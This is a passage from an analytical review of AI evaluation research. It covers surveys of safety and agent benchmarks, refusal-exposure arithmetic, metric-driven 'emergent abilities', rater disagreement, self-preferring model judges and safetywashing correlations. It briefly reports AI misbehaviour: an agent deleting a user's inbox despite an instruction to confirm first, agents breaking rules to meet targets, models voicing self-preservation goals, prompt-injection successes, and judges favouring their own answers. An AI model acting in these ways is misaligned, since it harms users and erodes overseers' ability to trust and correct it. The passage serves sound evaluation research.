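P is the share of papers on which the two experts gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. Guessing gives a score of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The average score over 30 questions was 0.52, which is moderate, but it was only 0.32 for whether a definition was contested and 0.12 for how the makers had sampled their items. The score for whether a paper defined its property was 0.07, because the experts agreed on only 54 per cent of the papers. Two people who each said "yes" at random 78 per cent of the time would agree on about 66 per cent. With so few papers, the low agreement may be due to chance, but it leaves the 78 per cent figure with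 little support. The experts may have found the questions vague, or the papers may describe these choices too poorly for specialists to work out what the makers did.

On a web page about the survey *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the team writes that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the experts coded what papers reported and did not test whether any benchmark was valid. Some evidence of validity appeared in 53.4 per cent of the papers, but the quality of a write-up may not match the quality of the test. The experts also judged that the claims matched the scope of the definition in 96 per cent of cases, and they mostly agreed with each other on this question. If they were right, most of the overstatement must happen later, when other people quote the scores.

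### What 210 safety benchmarks test

For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Cheng Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for benchmarks intended to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They read the benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. Interviewers use the same rule to decide when they have heard every kind of answer. The rule is less suitable for estimating percentages, because the benchmarks are not a random sample, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as rough trends. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding.

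| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test items | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Ties its definitions or measures to an outside framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
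| Gives a principled reason for those degrees | 14 | 7% |

The figure of 170 comes from a grid that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. The grid is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns".

| | People understand the risk | People do not understand it well |
|---|---|---|
| People are aware of it | Known knowns: 170 | Known unknowns: 33 |
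| People are not aware of it | Unknown knowns: 5 | Unknown unknowns: 2 |

A list of prompts known to provoke toxic replies tests a known known. GPTFuzz, which keeps altering prompts to find new ways past a model's defences, explores a known unknown, because its makers expect such weaknesses but don't know what form they will take. An unknown known is a danger that specialists elsewhere have documented but safety testers overlook. For example, CARNOVEL treats a model's failure on unfamiliar data as a safety problem, while most researchers treat it as a performance problem. An unknown unknown is something nobody foresaw, such as the herding that LLMArena found among interacting agents.

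The bottom row was bound to be nearly empty, because anyone who writes a test for a risk already knows about it. Only an open-ended search can count as a test for unknown unknowns, and even then the label is debatable. The other benchmark in that cell, for example, found that models sometimes express a desire for goals such as self-preservation, which AI-safety theorists had been predicting for years. The count of two is therefore due to the design of the surveyors' grid at least as much as to any neglect by benchmark makers.

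We learn more from the split between 170 and 33. Most makers write the triggers in advance, and few build something that looks for new ones. A fixed list is cheaper and gives every model the same test, which is what people usually want from a benchmark. A fixed list therefore favours dangers that somebody has already described, whatever its makers care about.

Pass/fail scoring has a similar attraction. A maker who grades severity has to say whether instructions for a weapon are ten times or a million times as bad as an insult, and critics can attack any answer. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 22 base their grades on the makers' own judgement or an AI model's labels, or give no reason for them. Counting each failure once avoids the argument, but it treats the weapon instructions and the insult as equally bad, which hardly anyone would defend.

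The survey's clearest sign of blind spots may be the 138 benchmarks that do not state which risks they leave out. Orr and Crawford's interviews suggest that fear of reviewers might explain why this statement is missing. Lack of money does not explain it, since adding a sentence about omissions costs almost nothing.

### From refusals to exposure

Yu and colleagues also object that a refusal rate ignores how often people make a given kind of request. A model that fails on 10 per cent of very rare requests will produce fewer bad replies than one that fails on 1 per cent of common ones. They propose a simple correction:

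$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

The example uses the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, on AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Its shares of real requests come from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged exchanges with ChatGPT.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Exposure per million requests |
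|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The last two rows of the paper's main table swap the refusal rates and exposures for violence and sexual content. Violence is listed with a refusal rate of 0.806 and an exposure of 0.0115, which belong to sexual content. The shares of requests are in the right places, so the listed exposures do not equal the share of requests multiplied by the proportion not refused. That calculation gives about 0.0015 for violence (0.194 × 0.0079) and about 0.0090 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593). The main text repeats the error and names violence as the category with the high exposure. An appendix covering 20 models has the correct labels, and the table above follows it.

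Yu and colleagues say the correction preserves the ranking of models. It does within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the overall ranking can change. On the four categories in the table, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85.1 per cent of requests and Llama 3 8B refuses 82.9 per cent. When the categories are weighted by real requests, however, Llama has fewer exposures, about 13,700 per million compared with 20,000 for Opus, because it refuses more of the sexual requests that dominate the total. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the weights, as in the three-task example near the beginning.

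Weighting by frequency also doesn't account for how bad each reply is. An unsafe reply about self-harm would have to be roughly a thousand times as bad as one with sexual content for the two categories to matter equally. Some people would say it is, particularly if much of the sexual content is fiction that adults asked for. The formula depends on the benchmark's prompts being as hard to refuse as real ones, and on WildChat's users resembling everyone else. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and offer the numbers as an illustration.

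A second calculation includes severity by estimating how much money copyright violations might cost the operator of a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. The operator receives 3.65 million requests a year, and about 1 per cent follow a known pattern for getting round a model's defences. GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6 per cent of such requests about copyright, about 0.2 per cent of violations lead to legal action, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000.

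The 0.2 per cent figure is the number of US copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, which assumes that every violation in a private chat leads to a notice. The typical award is also too low for calculating an expected cost, because it is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale. The calculation needs the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions pull upwards. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their average is about 13 times the midpoint, and using it raises the yearly cost by the same factor.

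Yu and colleagues then built a small benchmark of their own, testing how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimate that the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5 per cent. The estimates differ because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59 per cent of teenagers and Claude 3 per cent, a ratio of about 20 to one. Per teenager reached, the estimated harm from OpenAI's model is about 30 per cent lower. The estimate that includes reach would help a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the rate.

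### Who or what endangers an agent

An agent can do harm in more ways than a chatbot because it can delete files or send money. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases in early 2026, followed citations and found 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave. They sorted the benchmarks by where the danger comes from.

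| Source of danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Malicious content in web pages, emails and other data | 13 |
| Other agents | 9 |
| A task or situation that invites harm without any attacker | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the field concentrates on external threats, because 17 benchmarks involve a malicious user or a hostile environment and only six examine the agent's own tendencies. The gap narrows to 17 to 14 if all eight benchmarks in the middle row also count as tests of the agent's own tendencies. One of them, ODCV-Bench, gives an agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking ethical or legal rules. Nobody attacks the agent, so a violation looks like the agent's own failing.

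The six tests of agents' own tendencies all date from 2025 or 2026. Researchers may have cared less about scheming and shutdown resistance before then, but earlier agents were also too weak to scheme effectively. A survey in 2024 would have found no such tests, but their absence would not have shown which explanation was right.

A gap in the tests of memory is more convincing, because the evidence for it comes from outside the surveyors' categories. Six benchmarks focus on memory, and in all of them the danger comes from tampering with what an agent remembers or looks up. None checks whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses a long conversation to save space. In February 2026 a user named Summer Yue posted that she had told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. Li and colleagues attribute such incidents, which require no attacker, to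 this kind of condensing.

The benchmarks also resemble each other in method. Thirty-four of the 40 run in a sandbox, a simplified and isolated environment, and only one uses live websites. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on them.

### Do four tests agree?

Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of benchmark changes which models look safe. They compared 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. The percentages of unsafe outcomes for five of the models illustrate how much the results varied.

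| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

To summarise the agreement between the four rankings, the team used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and the analyst adds up each model's ranks:

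$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

R is a model's total, R̄ is the average total, m is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. Because Llama had no AgentHarm score, the calculation covers 11 models. W would be 1 if all four benchmarks had ranked the models identically, giving totals of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44, and 0 if every model had the average total of 24. The actual totals run from about 17 to 34.

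Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94. The p-value means that four unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94 per cent of the time. Because some models get similar ranks by luck, W averages 1/m for m unrelated rankings. That is 0.25 for four benchmarks, so 0.10 is rather low even for chance. When tied models share their average rank, the published scores instead give a W of between 0.15 and 0.20, which is still below 0.25. Ties matter a great deal because ten of the 11 models scored 0 on InjecAgent, which therefore barely ranks them.

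The experiment could also have missed some real agreement, because with 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Tests of different risks need not agree, so the conclusions of the four benchmarks are not necessarily "contradictory", as Li and colleagues call them. An agent that refuses a criminal's request may still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Convergent validity requires agreement only between tests of the same property. Psychologists also expect tests of different properties to be distinguishable, which they call discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the two together as the core of construct validity. If AgentHarm and AgentDojo, which test the two behaviours in the email example, ranked models identically, we might suspect that both were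 measuring something else, such as general capability. The low W does undermine any attempt to describe an agent's safety with a single number.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet their results differ sharply. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Some difference is natural because the attacks are not the same, but a gap this large is surprising. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo scores are genuine because four of its five simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly.

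Reversed scores would be just as consistent across workplaces. The documentation in the UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* describes a "security" metric that records whether the agent avoided doing the attacker's task, and the team subtracted this value from 1 to get the rate of successful attacks. If the software had recorded the opposite, the three models would have resisted every attack. Grok would then be the least safe of the 11 on all four benchmarks, and W would rise to roughly 0.5. Nothing in the published results proves that this happened, but the main finding depends on these scores, so someone should check the original logs before relying on it.

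### Reading the gaps

Li and colleagues call robustness a complete blind spot because none of the 40 benchmarks focuses on it. A robustness test might check whether an agent behaves just as safely when a user rephrases a request. The count of zero is accurate under the survey's rules, but different rules would have produced a different count. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but the survey treats a subject as primary coverage only if it is a stated objective of the benchmark. The survey also excludes tests of chatbots without tools and tests of agents' abilities, where researchers may well have studied rephrasing.

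Difficulty also explains part of this gap. The team recommends at least five paraphrases of every test case, which would multiply the cost of running a benchmark. Gaps that would be easy to fill are better evidence of benchmark makers' priorities, so their failure to report margins of error or state what a benchmark omits reveals more than the shortage of tests on live websites, which are expensive and could harm real people.

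These surveys also leave out some evaluations. Bean and colleagues excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. All three teams looked for benchmarks, so they would miss a company's private tests or week-long attempts by experts to break a model. A risk with no benchmark may still have been tested. A simple count also gives equal weight to a benchmark that every company advertises and one that nobody has run since its publication.

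### Checklists and what they can fix

All three teams end with advice. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, among them defining the property being measured, sampling items deliberately and analysing models' mistakes. They suggest that benchmark makers publish a completed checklist, with reasons for anything they skipped. They demonstrated the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judged the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, though its makers had not analysed models' errors. They wanted more clarity where people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

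Yu and colleagues' checklist has 37 items, each marked with the effort it requires. When they applied it to AIR 2024, seven items were fully met, 15 were partly met and 15 were missed. Many other benchmarks would probably do worse, because AIR 2024 is explicit about whose rules it applies and its makers checked their model judge against people. But counting items gives recording a random seed the same weight as consulting the people a system might harm, much as AILuminate counts every violation equally.

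Li and colleagues want every new agent benchmark to report how often agents refuse harmless requests, weight harms by severity, and combine safety and usefulness in a joint score. They also propose a common suite of eight to ten benchmarks, which would make results easier to compare but would turn the choices of a few teams into the field's standard, as happened with ImageNet. The joint score conflicts with the advice from Bean and colleagues to measure the parts of a complex property separately. It also requires deciding how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety, which no survey can determine.

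None of the three teams tested whether benchmarks that follow its advice predict real harm any better. Some items are clearly useful without such a test, such as a margin of error, which helps whatever the benchmark measures. The benefit of others is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues recommend asking affected communities whether the test scenarios match the harms they experience, and recording disagreement that a majority vote would erase. They cite a study in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. They also rate such consultation as one of the most demanding items on their list, and warn that such demands could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. If only wealthy laboratories could afford to meet the standard, fewer kinds of people would decide what counts as harm.

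## Experiments that change one design choice

To measure how much a design choice affects a benchmark's results, researchers keep the models fixed, change that one choice and compare the scores. Surveys can show how many benchmark makers made the same choice, but not this effect. In the cleanest experiments, researchers only rescore existing answers, so little else could explain a difference.

### Six winners from one set of scores

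In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks to work out which model would have won if the benchmark had contained only four of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produce six different winners and almost 60 different top threes.

The rankings are less unstable than six winners out of 55 suggest, because most of the models never win. Many models are small variations on the same design, so their scores are probably close. The number of different rankings does not show how far any model moved.

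A second example is Long Range Arena, which compares 11 models on tasks with very long inputs. The model with the best overall score comes first on none of the individual tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list, and it reaches the top three on only one. It keeps the lead if they drop the text or retrieval task, but loses it if they drop the nested-list or path-tracing task. Averaging favours all-rounders, so someone who only needs to search long documents would do better with the model that scores highest on retrieval.

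For 46 Atari games and seven learning algorithms, the team used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The ranking on a single game had an average tau of about 0.49 with the ranking by median score across all games, so a typical game puts about a quarter of the pairs of algorithms in the opposite order. Researchers often report the median because algorithms score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few games, such as Atlantis, and those games dominate the mean. The mean and the median also rank the algorithms differently.

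These results limit Hardt's claim that rankings survive a change of dataset. The ImageNet replications used new pictures but kept the task of naming what a picture shows, whereas Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks.

The effect persists in tests of current AI agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked for ways to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. Random selections preserved the full ranking reasonably well on average, but the worst random selection from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had a rank correlation of −0.19 with the full benchmark, slightly worse than ranking the models at random. When tasks of medium difficulty were chosen instead, the worst correlation was 0.56 on SciCode, which has few such tasks, and above 0.87 on benchmarks with enough of them. This makes sense because a task that every model passes or every model fails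 cannot help rank them.

### Ten steps in a row

The choice of metric can decide whether progress looks gradual or sudden. In the early 2020s researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", meaning that small models failed almost completely at certain tasks and larger ones abruptly succeeded. This mattered for safety because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the metric often creates the jump.

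Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{10}$$

| Accuracy per step | Chance of ten correct steps | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

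When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of ten correct steps rises from 0.35 to 0.60. As accuracy improves, this chance (the middle column) stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong steps falls steadily. A small test exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a 0.001 chance of success will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten and seem to have no ability.

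Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same arithmetic answers from models in the GPT-3 family, the largest of which had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, performance on the longer answers jumped suddenly with model size. When the team instead counted the tokens that would have to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the strict metric.

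The team also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that another researcher had listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench's makers used those metrics. The team ran a better test on Google's LaMDA models, whose sudden improvements on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team scored the probability the model gave each option instead of marking answers right or wrong. The team also produced an apparent emergent ability in small image networks. These networks reproduced pictures with steadily less error as they grew, but seemed to improve suddenly when the team counted only pictures below a chosen error limit.

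Other researchers have found jumps that a smoother metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training, using MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. On accuracy and on two continuous metrics, performance began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported jumps came from the analysis, not that real jumps were impossible.

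The arithmetic in the table does not depend on the model, so it also applies to current agents that work through long tasks. The strict metric is still reasonable, because someone who asks an agent to make a payment in ten steps needs all ten to be right. For that person, the rise from 0.35 to 0.60 is a real improvement. An evaluator who wants early warning of a dangerous skill has a good reason to count correct steps as well, because that count starts to rise while the strict score is still near zero.

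### Whose judgement of harm

A test of offensive language needs people to say which posts are offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate the same 15 posts. Five contained swear words, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

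People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so this one attitude accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. The raters' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. A benchmark maker who balanced a panel by race could therefore still choose one that over-represented some beliefs.

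The other posts produced smaller effects. People with more traditional values found swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Racist beliefs were barely related to rating posts in African American English as racist (0.09), and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. Because researchers cannot assign beliefs at random, the study cannot prove that beliefs cause the ratings, but it shows that a different panel would produce different labels.

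In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts and compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic language. On prejudiced posts, the program's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team calls this part of the work a pilot.

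Some earlier dataset makers had deliberately hired liberal workers, according to Sap and colleagues. That may be defensible, since few people would want those who deny that racism exists to define it. But it is a value judgement that users of the datasets need to know about.

Judgements of chatbots also vary. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 123 Americans, who each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. They had answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics from hate speech to the promotion of brands, and a single "yes" made that person's rating unsafe. Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations.

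The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed about 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe, and in 4 per cent the reverse happened. A benchmark using the experts' labels would therefore report a rate of unsafe conversations 26 percentage points higher than one using the crowd's labels for the same conversations. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying rules that the public does not know or does not share. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the team chose its sample to include many provocative conversations and roughly as many unsafe ones as safe ones.

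Most datasets use only three to five raters per item. If 40 per cent of the public would call a reply unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen people will call it unsafe 35 per cent of the time, so the label depends largely on who is on the panel. AILuminate's human labels come from panels of three. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from carelessness and badly worded questions.

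Better models will not make raters agree. As chatbots produce fewer replies that everyone considers dangerous, people may dispute a larger share of the remaining failures.

### A Christian marking scheme

Readers have to guess the DICES experts' standards from their labels, but *The Flourishing AI Benchmark* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) states its standards openly. The benchmark comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. In an earlier version, model judges scored chatbots' answers on seven areas of life, including health, money and faith, by standards meant to suit people of many beliefs. In the new version, the judges apply Christian standards.

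The average score of 20 models fell from 78 to 61 out of 100 under Christian standards instead of general ones, and every model lost at least ten points. Scores for faith dropped from 79 to 48, while scores for health dropped only from 80 to 75. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 fell from a tie for first place to a tie for eighth with Claude Opus 4, and a Qwen model took the lead.

In one example, a person is struggling to forgive a friend. A typical model suggested keeping a journal and talking to a therapist, and said that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This answer scored well under the general standards but poorly under the Christian ones, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. An answer that quoted the Bible and suggested prayer scored higher.

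Besides changing the marking scheme, the experiment gave the judges a new role, as a single Christian expert for each area of life. The paper describes the two versions' questions as identical in one place and as "aligned but revised" in another. If the questions differ, that could explain some of the drop. The team checked its results with a second judge, but the two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same company and may share biases.

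Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to "Procedural Secularism", a style that avoids religious commitments and relies on the language of therapy. A comparison with other traditions would have helped, because the models were not told what the user believed, and a Buddhist or Marxist marking scheme might have lowered the scores just as much. The team recognises that telling the models to answer from a Christian perspective might raise the scores, but leaves this for later work. Still, the general standards are not neutral either. They allow advice about forgiveness to earn high marks without mentioning God, a choice many religious people would disagree with.

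### Forced to pick a side

Other researchers have tried to measure models' political views with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them told the models to choose one of the four answers.

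Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same statements and options without that instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the most compliant model, from Mistral, chose one 76 per cent of the time. The team read 100 of the replies in which a model did not choose an option. In 95 per cent of them the model said it could not have an opinion, and in 63 per cent it gave arguments for both sides.

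The team then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models chose an option at least 81 per cent of the time under each of these instructions, but the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the team added the threats.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved by about three points on axes that run from −10 to 10, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some of the ten wordings tested and disagreed with them under others. When the researchers let models answer in their own words, as they would for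 a real user, the answers changed again.

Although their exact positions shifted, both models that the team tested with different wordings stayed on the libertarian left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the same test partly by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. But questionnaires that all force a choice can share the same fault, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a model would tell a user who asked for help with an essay on taxes.

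Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. The 2025 study still uses forced choice, though it acknowledges that this misses much of what a free answer would contain.

### When models mark their own work

Free answers are more realistic, but someone has to grade them, and the grader is increasingly another model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work, then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, without being told which model had written each one.

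The main measure compares how different judges rank the same answer:

$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{other judges}} - r_{\text{own judge}}$$

If the seven other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, D is 2. Writing better answers doesn't raise a model's D, because both ranks are for the same text. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias remained when the team removed the marking criteria, and naming the author of each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

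Loyalty to a brand is a poor explanation for the bias, which appears when names are hidden and shrinks slightly when they are shown. A model may write the kind of answer it rates highly. If it gives high marks for long lists of caveats, it will probably write them too. D does not show that the model is wrong and the other judges are right, since it does not compare either with a doctor's ranking. But a benchmark with only one judge still gives that judge's own model an advantage. A review that Ansari and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

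A panel of judges reduces the problem. If all eight models judge and their rankings count equally, a model's vote for itself improves its average rank by only 1.22 ÷ 8, or about 0.15 places. A panel works less well if the judges are related. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that read images as well as text, found self-preference in all of them. Among four models based on Qwen, the judge also favoured the other model in nine of the 12 possible pairings. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a less consistent pattern when judges compared answers from Gemini and Claude, though it used only 50 pairs for that comparison.

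The evidence on whether judges still prefer longer answers is mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two summaries about 74 per cent of the time, even though the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This preference may not be a bias, because a longer summary can contain more of the article.

*Judging the Judges* separated length from content by adding filler to answers. On its scale, zero means no preference and positive scores favour the padded version. Llama 3.3 scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges tested chose it at least 88 per cent of the time.

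*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. The study used a different measure from the others, so its figures are not comparable with theirs, and it warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or marking criteria. Length bias now seems to depend on the judge and the task, whereas Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all eight recent models they tested.

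### The same effect from different motives

Dehghani and colleagues write that all benchmarks "by design, encode values about what is salient and important", but their experiment cannot show this. The winner would have changed just as often if SuperGLUE's makers had picked the same eight tasks at random. Experiments of this kind measure how much a design choice affects the result, whether the makers chose out of conviction, habit or a shortage of money.

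Röttger and colleagues found that some researchers who gave models the Political Compass Test forced them to choose an answer because they believed this would reveal the models' underlying biases. Others did so only because the questionnaire accepts nothing but its four options. Only the first reason reflects a theory about what a model's opinions are. Both groups used the same method and would have obtained the same scores, so readers can learn their reasons only from their written explanations.

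Experiments can still change what later design choices reveal about evaluators. Ansari and colleagues have measured self-preference in current models, so a benchmark maker who lets one company's model grade its rivals has less excuse for not knowing that the model may favor its own answers. The benchmark maker may still have chosen a single judge to save computing, since a panel of eight takes roughly eight times as much.

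## Statistical studies of what benchmark scores measure

If the models that do best on an honesty test are nearly always the ones that do best at mathematics, the honesty test may be measuring general ability instead. Researchers can check for this by giving many models many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this with the leading safety benchmarks of the time. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

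### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and GSM8K. Ren and colleagues rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, because otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as far as possible:

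$$C_i = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k z_{ik}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k^2 = 1$$

Here z is model i's rescaled score on test k, w is the test's weight, and C is the model's capabilities score. The condition on the right stops the spread from growing just because the weights do. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models in the study, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

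This component accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores, a figure that mostly reflects how strongly the tests correlate. The average correlation between two tests is 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12, or 70.2 per cent, of the variation, and all 12 weights would be equal. The capabilities score is therefore probably close to a plain average.

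The last step compares the models' order by capabilities score with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. Suppose five models rank in the same order for capability and safety, except that the third and fourth swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. If instead the most capable model ranks fourth for safety and the others keep their order, ρ is 0.4. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages and treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

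### What 26 chat models showed

The models are long out of date, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher number always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising common moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences, graded by a model | 78.7% |
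| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences, by users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Reliance on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
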